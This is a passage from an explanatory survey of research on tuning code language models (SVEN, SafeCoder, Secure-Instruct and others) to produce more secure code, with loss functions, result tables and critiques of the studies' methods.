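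The extra 14,404 pairs therefore did more harm than good, even though some of them must have been real fixes. This is partly because SVEN's training treats every changed token as relevant to security. If a commit only renames a function, the mask still marks the new name in the "fixed" version and the old name in the "vulnerable" one. The language-modelling loss then trains the secure prefix to produce the new name, and the contrastive loss trains it to avoid the old one, although neither name affects security. The KL loss cannot limit the damage, because it does not apply to marked tokens. A bad pair can therefore weaken the security signal and interfere with ordinary code generation.

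This makes SVEN more vulnerable to bad data than ordinary fine-tuning on a cleaned corpus. Any flawed function that Improta and colleagues' filter missed was only one example among millions. A wrong pair in SVEN's training set gives the model false information about which code is safe, and the set has only a few hundred correct pairs to outweigh it.

The larger set mixed false fixes, reorganised code and fixes specific to one project, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from each. Training on it also took about 19 times as long, so the prefix had more opportunity to move away from the base model, which could explain part of the loss of function. A third version trained on 803 randomly chosen uncurated pairs would have separated the effect of data quality from the effect of more training. Even so, adding 18 times as much data from the same sources did not make up for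 the lack of checking.

The curated data was not enough without the prefix and its losses. He and Vechev also fine-tuned all of CodeGen-2.7B's weights on this data, with a comment above each program stating whether the code was secure or vulnerable. The comment had no effect on the security of the tuned model's code, and the model could no longer write working code. Adding the comment to the prompt without any tuning did not affect security either. Tuning all the weights might still work with better-designed losses and more varied data, an approach that He, Vero and colleagues compared with SVEN when they developed SafeCoder.

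### Weaknesses outside the training data

No set of fix pairs can cover every weakness, so He and Vechev also tested CodeGen-2.7B on weaknesses missing from the training data. On four of these, tested with 12 more of the Copilot scenarios, SVEN raised the security rate from 53.4 to 77.1 per cent. On 13 others, tested with 17 scenarios from the SecurityEval dataset, the rate rose only from 49.1 to 57.3 per cent.

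Part of the larger gain came from buffer overflow (CWE-119), which was not entirely new to SVEN. In MITRE's catalogue, it is the broader class that contains out-of-bounds reads and writes, and SVEN had trained on both. The prefix also helped with hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) and unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502), which are less closely related to the training data. In one scenario on file permissions (CWE-732), however, the security rate fell by 19.9 percentage points.

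With SVEN's prefix, CodeGen was more likely to avoid unsafe loading by reading YAML files in Python with `safe_load`, even though that function appears nowhere in SVEN's training set. He and Vechev think this is probably because the training set contains other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. CodeGen must have learned about `safe_load` in pretraining, which fits the view that a prefix draws on what a model has already learned.

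SVEN was also tested on 17 scenarios covering 13 weaknesses absent from its training data. It brought a clear improvement in only five, including ones on weak cryptography and on storing a password unencrypted in a cookie, and most of the rest barely changed. The average gain was 8 percentage points, compared with 33 for weaknesses in the training data. A developer who needs protection against a particular weakness would be unwise to rely on training data that omits it, and He and Vechev recommend a more comprehensive training set.

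### Later comparisons with simpler tuning

SVEN is still a common baseline. *DeepGuard*, for example, reran it on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a newer open model. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested SVEN and six other methods that train a small number of parameters, using eight open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. Their results suggest that simpler training objectives may do just as well when the data is good.

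For training data, Lee and colleagues collected 140,668 Python programs that had passed three static analysers. Three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and correcting the code where automatic repairs failed. The other methods used the ordinary next-token loss on these programs, without vulnerable examples, masks or a contrastive loss.

Lee and colleagues measured the share of all generated programs that both compiled and passed the security checks. SVEN raised this share for all eight base models, by 0.2 to 13.4 percentage points. Prompt-tuning, which adds learned virtual tokens only at the model's input rather than at every layer, beat SVEN on all eight, by 0.6 to 8.4 points. Ordinary prefix-tuning beat it on six. SVEN did not reduce functional correctness here, since pass@1 on HumanEval rose for every model, by less than half a point.

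The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's tables disagree. One gives each model's overall rate across six temperatures, and another gives the rate at each temperature for what should be the same programs. For CodeLlama-7B with SVEN, the overall rate is 68.3 per cent, but the rates at the six temperatures average 61.5 per cent, slightly below the base model's average of 61.7. SVEN's average is also below the base model's for two of the CodeGen2 models. Prompt-tuning outperforms SVEN for all eight models in both tables, so its advantage over SVEN is more reliable than the size of any gain.

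The comparison may also be unfair to SVEN. Lee and colleagues say that they used identical datasets for every method, but their training set contains only secure programs, and SVEN's contrastive loss requires a vulnerable version of each. The results suggest that a large, carefully checked set of secure programs can improve a frozen model without vulnerable examples, but they do not show that the contrastive loss is useless when fix pairs are available.

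## SafeCoder: adding security examples to instruction tuning

SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues published a year after SVEN, adds security examples to instruction tuning, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It mixes fix pairs with ordinary instruction examples in one training run and changes the model's weights, whereas SVEN adds a prefix to a model that is already trained. Six open models had security rates of 59 to 70 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning and about 90 per cent with SafeCoder. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* calls the method the "de facto standard" in its field. However, SafeCoder's gains were largely limited to the weaknesses covered in its training data.

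### Two kinds of examples in one run

Asking an instruction-tuned model for secure code improves security only slightly. He, Vero and colleagues gave four such models a plain task description, the same description with a general request for secure code, and the same description with a warning about the specific weakness being tested. The general request raised the security rate by 2 to 5 percentage points and the specific warning by 3 to 8. Few programmers would know in advance which weakness to name, so even the larger gain overstates what most would see in practice.

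SafeCoder therefore adds security examples to the ordinary examples used in instruction tuning. The ordinary examples for the three coding models were 33,000 programming instructions with answers, and those for the three general-purpose models were 18,000 conversations between users and commercial chatbots. Each security example consists of an instruction and two programs that carry it out, one secure and one vulnerable.

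In the paper's illustration, the instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key. RSA is a method of encryption and digital signing whose strength depends on the length of the key. The two programs, adapted from a real fix on GitHub, differ in one number:

```python
# Secure version
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)

# Vulnerable version
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
```

The 1024-bit key works, but it is too weak. NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* disallows RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits for creating signatures and permits them only for checking old ones. The instruction mentions neither security nor key length, so the model has to learn to choose 2048 bits without being told to.

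As in SVEN, a loss mask marks the tokens that differ between the two versions, here the key size. Let $i$ be the instruction, $o^{s}$ the secure program and $o^{v}$ the vulnerable one, with masks $m^{s}$ and $m^{v}$. The two security losses are

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_{t} m^{s}_t \log P(o^{s}_t \mid o^{s}_{<t}, i),$$

$$L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_{t} m^{v}_t \log\bigl(1 - P(o^{v}_t \mid o^{v}_{<t}, i)\bigr).$$

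The first loss, $L_{\text{sec}}$, is the usual likelihood loss, restricted to the marked tokens of the secure program. The second, $L_{\text{vul}}$, is an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the marked tokens of the vulnerable program become less probable. Training draws examples at random from the combined set. Ordinary examples use the standard instruction-tuning loss on the whole answer, and security examples use $L_{\text{sec}} + L_{\text{vul}}$.

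Neither security loss covers the unmarked code, which makes up about 91 per cent of the tokens in the fixes the team collected. SafeCoder also has no KL loss to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, and instead relies on the ordinary examples to teach and preserve general ability.

### How the unlikelihood loss works

Suppose, for simplicity, that the key size is a single token. The penalty for the insecure choice then depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gives to "1024":

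| Probability of "1024" | Penalty, $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 |

The penalty is close to zero when the insecure token is unlikely and rises steeply as its probability approaches 1. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds as much to the penalty as raising it from 0 to 0.90. If a model gives the insecure token "1024" a probability of 0.90 and the secure token "2048" a probability of 0.08, the two security losses add up to 4.83. If training changes these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.88, the total drops to 0.23.

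The correction is also stronger when the insecure token is more probable. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the penalty with respect to the score of "1024" equals that token's probability, $p$, so training pushes the score down 90 times as hard at a probability of 0.90 as at 0.01. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss and minimising $\log p$ would be simpler, but it would push hardest when the insecure token was already rare. Because $\log p$ has no lower limit, training could also go on distorting the model long after the problem had disappeared.

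The unlikelihood loss raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, without specifying which one should replace the penalized token. If the model gives 0.7 to "1024", 0.2 to "2048" and 0.1 to "512", the penalty alone makes both "2048" and "512" more likely, although a 512-bit key is weaker still. The likelihood loss on the secure program is needed to favour "2048" in particular.

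The unlikelihood loss comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, who used it to stop language models repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43 per cent of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. They mostly penalised words that had already appeared, whereas SafeCoder penalises insecure tokens. SVEN's contrastive loss has a similar purpose, but it needs a second, insecure prefix for comparison, while the unlikelihood loss needs only the model being trained.

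### From 145 million commits to 465 fixes

He and Vechev had checked SVEN's fix pairs by hand. For SafeCoder, the team built a mostly automatic pipeline that searched public GitHub projects.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Commits searched | over 145 million |
| Small changes whose messages match security keywords | 150,000 |
| Commits that CodeQL could analyse | 25,000 |
| Fixes that CodeQL confirmed | 1,211 |
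| Examples after rebalancing and cleaning | 465 |

A quick first filter compares each commit message with a list of keywords for each weakness and rejects changes to more than 40 lines or more than two files, since large changes usually do more than fix a flaw. CodeQL then analyses the whole project before and after the commit. This analysis failed for five in six candidates, typically because of missing libraries. The pipeline accepts a commit as a fix if CodeQL finds a given weakness before the change and none afterwards. It then extracts the changed functions, and GPT-4 writes an instruction describing what both versions do, without mentioning security.

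This check would reject the directory rename that one of SVEN's source datasets had listed as a fix. It is less effective when a commit fixes a vulnerability and also changes an unrelated function, because the pipeline treats both functions as part of the fix. The pipeline also misses any weakness that CodeQL has no rule for. CodeQL later scored the tuned models as well, so SafeCoder's evaluation has the same limitation as Improta and colleagues' experiment.

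Two weaknesses dominated the 1,211 confirmed fixes, so the team discarded many examples of both. They also removed a few cases where CodeQL was probably wrong, and added 10 examples of null pointer dereference (CWE-476) because the ones from GitHub were too similar. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance on manual cleaning and argue that the method will be hard to extend to more weaknesses because it finds so few examples in so many commits.

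The 465 examples cover 23 CWE entries in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, C/C++, Go and Java, but very unevenly. Cross-site scripting has 76 examples, while incorrect file permissions (CWE-732) has one. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268 examples across 25 CWE entries. Nine-tenths of the examples were for training.

To reduce the imbalance, the team copied examples of each rare combination of weakness and language until the combination had at least 20 examples, or 40 for the general-purpose models. In tests on StarCoder-1B, with five training runs per setting, copying raised the average security rate and made the runs more consistent, but raising the minimum above 20 brought little further benefit. Even with the copies, the ordinary set was 5 or 12 times as large as the security set, depending on the type of model, so SafeCoder added little to the training time.

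### Results for six models

The main test has 60 scenarios. He, Vero and colleagues took 18 from SVEN's evaluation and adapted the other 42 from examples in CodeQL's repository, with at least one for every combination of weakness and language in the newly collected data. Each model generated 100 programs per scenario.

| Model | Security, ordinary tuning | Security, SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary tuning | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
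|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

SafeCoder removed between 70 and 79 per cent of the insecure programs that remained after ordinary tuning. The gains were similar for coding and general-purpose models, and for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Phi-2 wrote clearly more secure code than the other models before any tuning, but ranked in the middle afterwards. The models' similar final rates suggest that the security examples mattered more than the starting model, at least for weaknesses the examples cover.

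### The price of "security-for-free"

He, Vero and colleagues describe the result as "security-for-free", meaning that SafeCoder greatly improved security with a negligible loss of usefulness compared with ordinary instruction tuning. HumanEval pass@1 fell slightly for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points and by 1.6 on average. This is equivalent to between one and five of the benchmark's 164 problems per model.

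Any one of these differences could be noise, but six falls out of six are harder to dismiss, since that would happen only about once in 64 times if rises and falls were equally likely. The losses are also proportionally larger for the weaker models. Llama2-7B lost about one in nine of its correct first attempts, though this is a smaller share than the one in six that CodeGen-2.7B lost with SVEN's prefix.

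Other tests showed no consistent loss. On MBPP, a second set of short Python problems, pass@1 changed by no more than 0.1 points for four models, fell by 2.7 for CodeLlama-7B and rose by 5.6 for Phi-2. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 1.5 points. SafeCoder raised security by an average of 26 points and lowered HumanEval scores by one or two points, a trade-off most developers would probably accept.

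SafeCoder's measured effect on HumanEval scores also depends on the baseline. Four of the six models scored higher with SafeCoder than they had before any instruction tuning, and CodeLlama-7B rose from 28.6 to 35.9 per cent. Phi-2 fell from 51.2 to 46.1 per cent, but ordinary instruction tuning alone accounted for more than half of that loss.

None of these benchmarks shows whether the secure programs worked, because the 60 security scenarios had no unit tests. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of SafeCoder's developers, lists this as a limitation of SafeCoder and similar methods. Later tests of security and function together gave mixed results. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026), SafeCoder's recipe raised secure-pass@1 from 60.0 to 75.3 per cent for one newer model, but Li and colleagues found a fall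 from 8.9 to 7.1 per cent for CodeLlama-7B on a different benchmark.

### Which parts of SafeCoder matter

He, Vero and colleagues retrained StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 with one part of the method removed at a time to find which parts produced the gains.

| Version | StarCoder-1B, security | Phi-2, security | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning only | 62.9% | 69.9% | 20.4% | 48.3% |
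| SafeCoder without the 465 new examples | 74.1% | 69.2% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| SafeCoder without loss masks | 79.9% | 80.3% | 20.1% | 47.1% |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% | 19.3% | 46.7% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The new data mattered most, since Phi-2 tuned with only SVEN's 803 pairs was no more secure than after ordinary tuning. This is partly because 42 of the 60 test scenarios cover combinations of weakness and language from the new data. The comparison is good evidence that a model needs examples of the weaknesses it is meant to avoid, but it provides little evidence about whether the automatic pipeline produces better examples than checking by hand.

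Security training in one language sometimes made code in another language more secure. SVEN's pairs are all in Python, C or C++. After training on them, StarCoder-1B wrote only secure programs for a path traversal task in JavaScript, where ordinary tuning had produced none. It still wrote no secure programs on similar tasks in Ruby and Java until the new data raised the rates to 99 per cent in Ruby and 100 per cent in Java. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on Python fixes will make its code secure in other languages.

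Removing the masks lowered security by 11 or 12 points. Without them, the security losses apply to every token in both the secure and insecure programs. The likelihood loss then makes the code they share more likely while the unlikelihood loss makes it less likely, and the few tokens that matter for security contribute only a small part of the training signal. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered security by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2. (The paper's text gives 10.6 for Phi-2, but its table implies 11.9.) Secure examples alone thus produced most of the improvement for StarCoder-1B, while Phi-2 relied more on the penalty for insecure code.

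The averages hide poor results in some scenarios. With full SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B wrote only secure programs in 42 of the 60 scenarios, but in a few others it did worse than after ordinary tuning. The table shows the security rates for five tasks.

| Task | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder without the new examples | Full SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an RSA key size, Python | 83% | 82% | 100% |
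| Generate an RSA key, Go | 54% | 81% | 24% |
| Generate an RSA key pair, Java | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash a password, Python | 97% | 93% | 3% |
| Select items from a database, Go | 81% | 100% | 5% |

Even for the weakness the paper uses as an illustration, results improved in only one of three languages. A shortage of examples may explain the RSA results, since the new data has only three examples of weak encryption keys in Python, three in Go and one in Java. A shortage can't explain the result on the password task, because the data has 23 Python examples of weak cryptography (CWE-327).

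One possible cause is that the right fix depends on the purpose of the code. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 is a proper fix for many uses of hashing, but SHA-256 is too fast to protect passwords well. A model that learned this replacement from the fixes could apply it to passwords and fail the test. This explanation is consistent with SafeCoder's score of 100 per cent on the other Python hashing task, which checks a certificate, but confirming it would require reading the generated programs. The new data has eight examples relevant to the database task in Go, and the cause of the collapse on that task is unclear.

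### SVEN and SafeCoder on the same data

SVEN's published results come from older models and a smaller dataset, so they are not a fair basis for comparison. He, Vero and colleagues therefore trained StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 with an adapted version of SVEN on SafeCoder's security data. They started from the models that had already gone through ordinary instruction tuning, then trained them further on the security examples alone, with the total loss

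$$L = L_{\text{sec}} + L_{\text{vul}} + w_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ is SVEN's KL loss. They tried eight values of the weight $w_{\text{KL}}$, doubling it each time from 0.2 to 25.6.

No value gave SVEN both the highest security rate and the highest HumanEval score. In general, versions with higher security rates had lower HumanEval scores. SafeCoder scored well on both. He, Vero and colleagues attribute the trade-off to SVEN's conflicting aims, because it uses a single loss both to change the model and to keep it as it was.

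The range of the data may also matter. SVEN's KL loss preserves the model's behaviour only on the programs in the security set, about a thousand pieces of mostly security-related code. SafeCoder's ordinary examples cover tens of thousands of varied tasks, so they provide much more information about what the model should still be able to do.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Unlike the adapted SVEN, SafeCoder teaches security during instruction tuning rather than afterwards, and it uses ordinary examples instead of a KL loss. A third version that added ordinary examples to SVEN's later training stage would have shown which difference matters. The adapted SVEN also changed all the model's weights and replaced the contrastive loss with the unlikelihood loss. The results therefore apply to SVEN's general strategy of patching a finished model, not to the learned prefix that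 He and Vechev originally proposed.

SVEN's strategy still has the practical advantage that a developer can apply it to an existing assistant, whereas SafeCoder requires repeating the instruction tuning, which is difficult without the original examples. He, Vero and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCoder does not handle models that have already been instruction-tuned or pretrained models used for code completion.

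### Weaknesses outside the training data

He, Vero and colleagues also tested four of the models on 15 Python scenarios covering ten CWE entries missing from SafeCoder's training data. The entries included hard-coded credentials, code injection and writing untrusted input to a log.

| Model | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |
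| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |

The average gain was 1.6 points, compared with 25 for the same four models in the main test. He, Vero and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly to new weaknesses. Mistral-7B is the only possible exception, but there are so few scenarios that a model would gain 6.7 points by going from always insecure to always secure in one of them. Changes in two scenarios could account for all of Mistral-7B's improvement, and a partial change in one could account for StarCoder-1B's decline.

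An independent test also found smaller gains on a wider range of weaknesses. Li and colleagues ran the two released SafeCoder models on 93 scenarios covering 44 CWEs, at least 19 of which are absent from SafeCoder's training data. The security rate rose from 47.6 per cent for the pretrained model to 60.6 per cent with SafeCoder for CodeLlama-7B, and from 51.5 to 60.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. In the original main test, both models had gained 34 percentage points over their pretrained versions.

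Li and colleagues did not test the same models after ordinary instruction tuning, so the security examples may account for only part of the 13- and 9-point gains. In the original test, ordinary tuning added 10 points for CodeLlama-7B and 8 for Mistral-7B. If ordinary tuning contributed as much here, SafeCoder's security examples added very little on average across the 44 weaknesses.

The failure to generalise is understandable given what the model learns from the masked losses. An example about RSA keys makes "2048" more likely than "1024" after a particular piece of code, but it doesn't teach the model why 2048 is better or to look for flaws in general, so little could transfer to, say, hard-coded passwords. *SecPI* instead trains models that reason in text before they answer to consider which weaknesses the code for a task might have. Wang, Mündler and colleagues write that, as far as they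 know, no earlier method of this kind had generalised strongly across types of weakness. In their experiment, a model trained only on injection problems also wrote secure, working code more often on memory-safety tasks.

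## Supervised tuning on more fixes and on synthetic examples

SafeCoder's developers got only 465 training examples from 145 million commits, so many weaknesses had few examples or none. Other researchers have tried to address this shortage by using thousands of fixes without checking each one, by having large models write examples, or by writing a few dozen by hand. Unchecked fixes improved security by a few percentage points at best. Examples written by large models improved it more, at least in tests of the weaknesses those examples covered.

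### Tuning on 4,900 unchecked fixes

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, combined three public datasets of vulnerability fixes into a single dataset of 4,900 commits from 580 projects. They removed duplicates but do not describe checking the whole set by hand. One of the three sources, Big-Vul, has many wrong labels. Several of the team later developed Secure-Instruct.

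They trained CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on the fixed versions of the code, without masks or vulnerable examples. To save computation, they froze the original weights and used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network, and IA3, which trains even fewer parameters.

The test had 26 scenarios in C and 26 in C++, covering 11 CWE entries. Each model wrote 30 programs per scenario, or 780 per language, and CodeQL checked those that compiled. The table shows the highest security rate for each model and language, all achieved with LoRA.

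| Model and language | Training examples | Security rate, base | Security rate, tuned | Secure programs of 780, base | Secure programs of 780, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2, C | Blocks | 56.0% | 62.4% | 403 | 444 |
| CodeGen2, C++ | Functions | 62.4% | 64.2% | 390 | 344 |
| CodeLlama, C | Blocks | 60.4% | 60.7% | 443 | 397 |
| CodeLlama, C++ | Functions | 59.7% | 65.1% | 384 | 343 |

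The largest gains were 6.4 percentage points in C and 5.4 in C++, each the best of 16 results for that language. The average change over all 32 results was a gain of only about 1 point.

In three of the table's four rows, the tuned model wrote fewer secure programs than the base model because fewer of its programs compiled. Across all 32 results, this happened in 22. For CodeLlama in C++, the number of programs that compiled fell from 643 to 527, which more than cancelled out the higher security rate.

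Li and colleagues read some of the failed programs and found that the most common error was using names the program had never declared. Training on real fixes may encourage this mistake, because code from a large project often refers to functions and variables defined in other files.

Tuning had mixed effects on whether the code worked. On a C++ version of HumanEval, CodeLlama's pass@1 rose from 11.95 to 13.96 per cent in the best case, while CodeGen2's fell from 9.93 to 6.16 per cent in the worst. Li and colleagues conclude that tuning did not reduce functional correctness, since they found no significant difference on most of the 164 problems. But they tested each problem separately, with only ten programs per model, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss spread over many problems.

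### Why functions and blocks did best

Li and colleagues prepared the same commits in four ways: whole changed files (14,622), only the functions containing changes (32,244), only the nearest blocks around the changes (79,464), and only the changed lines (1.2 million). A block is a unit of code inside a function, such as the body of a loop.

Across eight combinations of model, tuning method and language, tuning on blocks gave the highest security rate in four, functions in two, single lines in two and whole files in none. Li and colleagues think that smaller examples help because they leave out code unrelated to the fix. A fix may change three lines in a thousand-line file, and without a mask the model learns equally from all thousand.

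Training on single lines removes this noise, but it also removes the context. A model learns little from a bounds check unless it also sees the array access that the check protects. SVEN's loss mask also removes the noise, but it keeps the context.

The advantage of blocks and functions is not firmly established. Some of the margins were well below 1 percentage point. Training also made two passes through each dataset, so the models trained on blocks got more examples than those trained on files.

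A separate test of dataset size was also inconclusive. Li and colleagues took 507 commits that fixed buffer errors (CWE-119) and trained models on samples of increasing size. When the sample grew from 100 commits to the full set, the security rate rose in five of eight comparisons and fell in three. For CodeGen2 with LoRA, it rose from 62.5 to 79.2 per cent in C but fell from 81.2 to 62.5 per cent in C++. Each result came from only 90 programs, so chance strongly affected the rates. Adding the last seven commits raised CodeLlama's C++ rate with LoRA from 66.1 to 83.6 per cent, far more than seven fixes could plausibly explain.

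### Secure-Instruct's synthetic examples

For Secure-Instruct, Li and colleagues had other models write the training examples instead of searching for real fixes. They started from MITRE's pages on 44 CWE entries, which describe each weakness and illustrate it with code.

In the first of two schemes, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,560 deliberately vulnerable programs. CodeQL and SonarQube agreed on the flaw in only 475 of them. The models then wrote five repairs for each of the 475, and the team reran the analysers to keep only the successful repairs. Removing programs that closely resembled the test scenarios left 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, which covered only 25 of the 44 weaknesses.

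In the second scheme, the models wrote secure programs directly, and the team kept those in which neither analyser found a vulnerability. This produced 15,600 programs covering all 44 weaknesses. A language model wrote an instruction for every program in both sets. Generating the secure programs cost about $224.

Li and colleagues trained on the pairs with SafeCoder's losses and mixed in ordinary programming examples to preserve function. They used standard instruction tuning for the secure programs. The table compares both versions with the base models and with the two models that SafeCoder's developers released.

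| Model | Version | Security rate, CWEBench | Secure, CWEval | Secure-pass@1, CWEval | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Base | 47.6% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 25.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 60.6% | 17.4% | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| | Secure-Instruct, pairs | 64.4% | 31.2% | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| | Secure-Instruct, secure only | 69.8% | 33.7% | 22.9% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 51.5% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 23.0% |
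| | SafeCoder | 60.4% | 17.4% | 11.5% | 31.3% |
| | Secure-Instruct, pairs | 61.3% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 31.6% |
| | Secure-Instruct, secure only | 66.4% | 27.9% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B | Base | 48.8% | 17.9% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| | Secure-Instruct, pairs | 49.0% | 17.7% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| | Secure-Instruct, secure only | 57.0% | 16.4% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| StarCoder-1B | Base | 55.4% | 16.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
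| | Secure-Instruct, pairs | 63.4% | 16.4% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| | Secure-Instruct, secure only | 67.5% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 10.9% |

CWEBench is the team's own set of 93 scenarios, scored with CodeQL. CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE entries and runs security and functional tests on the generated programs.

CodeLlama-7B was the clearest success. Its secure-pass@1 rose from 8.9 to 22.9 per cent, more than three times SafeCoder's 7.1 per cent, but more than three quarters of its answers were still insecure, broken or both. Training on the pairs also cut HumanEval pass@1 almost in half for CodeGen2-7B and StarCoder-1B, despite the ordinary programming examples in the mix.

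The comparison with SafeCoder on CWEBench favours Secure-Instruct, because the secure-only set covers every weakness in that benchmark and SafeCoder's training data lacks many of them. Broad coverage is an advantage of generating examples, since a developer can request examples of any weakness that MITRE describes. But the comparison cannot show that training on a synthetic example is more effective than training on a real fix for the same weakness.

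Some of the improvement may have come from imitating stronger models' code in general, rather than from learning secure coding. GPT-4o and Claude were much better at programming than the models tuned on their output, and CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval rose by 10 points after training on their secure programs. Li and colleagues did not tune a model on ordinary programs from GPT-4o and Claude, a control that would have measured this effect.

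To test the effect of quantity, they cut the 15,600 secure programs to 865. The four models then gained an average of 9 points over their base versions on CWEBench, compared with 14 points from the full set, so an 18-fold increase in data added about 5 points. The smaller set also did about as well as the 856 pairs, so there was no sign that the pairs' vulnerable halves were necessary. However, training on the pairs used a different loss, so this comparison does not isolate the value of vulnerable examples.

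### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, used a much smaller dataset. They wrote 54 secure examples for each of four languages, and CodeQL found no weaknesses in them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 separately for each language. They also tested GPT-5, but OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it.

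The test used ten of the Python scenarios from Majdinasab and colleagues' Copilot replication, with translations into JavaScript, Java and Go. Each model wrote ten programs per scenario. Before any intervention, about 70 per cent of the 2,000 programs contained at least one weakness. This figure includes any weakness that the checks found, such as a placeholder password or a missing limit on requests, so it is not comparable with the 40 per cent that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot.

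The researchers compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. One showed the model an insecure answer to avoid, and another listed secure practices. The third, called meta prompting, used secure-coding instructions that the model had written itself, and it worked best of the three. The table shows average results for the four models that could be fine-tuned.

| Language | Programs with a weakness at first | Fall in weaknesses, fine-tuning | Fall in weaknesses, meta prompting | Unit tests passed at first | Unit tests passed after fine-tuning |
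|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 69% | 80% | 73% | 92% | 90% |
| Go | 51% | 87% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| JavaScript | 87% | 51% | 25% | 95% | 85% |
| Java | 77% | 41% | 20% | 90% | 94% |

The paper labels these decreases as changes in the number of programs with a weakness, but they are probably changes in the number of weaknesses. Otherwise, o4-mini would have produced 112 vulnerable programs out of 100 when shown insecure JavaScript.

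Fine-tuning had a larger average effect than meta prompting in every language, although meta prompting did better in two of the 16 model-language combinations and tied in one. Total severity fell more than the number of weaknesses. In Java, fine-tuning removed 41 per cent of the weaknesses but reduced their total severity by 75 per cent, because the remaining ones were less dangerous.

However, the test gave fine-tuning a large advantage. The 54 training examples were secure completions of the same ten scenarios, so the tuned models had already seen good answers to the test questions. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried three new scenarios involving weaknesses that the training examples covered. Much of the benefit remained. GPT-4.1 reduced severity by 83 per cent on the new Python scenarios, compared with 74 per cent on the original ones, while DeepSeek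 reduced it by 61 per cent on the new Java scenarios, compared with 79 per cent. No scenario tested a weakness absent from the training examples.

Fine-tuning reduced functionality most in Go, where it also improved security most. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the unit tests, and the share that passed fell from 86 to 71 per cent. Meta prompting caused a similar drop in Go. The paper reports security and function separately, so some of the apparently repaired Go programs may no longer work correctly.

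### New weaknesses from repairs

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also checked whether each method introduced types of weakness absent from the model's original programs for a scenario. On average across the four tuned models, fine-tuning did so in about 11 per cent of the combinations of scenario and language, compared with 19 to 22 per cent for the three kinds of prompt. For GPT-4.1, however, fine-tuning introduced new weaknesses slightly more often than meta prompting, in 15 per cent of combinations compared with 12.5 per cent.

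Some of the new weaknesses came from attempts to make the code safer. To block hostile input, models often added a regular expression, a pattern that text must match. Some patterns take an extremely long time to check against carefully chosen text, so an attacker can freeze the program by submitting such text (CWE-1333). With meta prompting, DeepSeek also tended to add logging. If the program writes a visitor's input to the log unchanged, the visitor can forge log entries (CWE-117).

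A check limited to one target weakness, as in SVEN's and SafeCoder's evaluations, would miss these side effects. A model could replace a cross-site scripting flaw with a slow regular expression and still get a perfect score.

### Where data curation becomes targeted tuning

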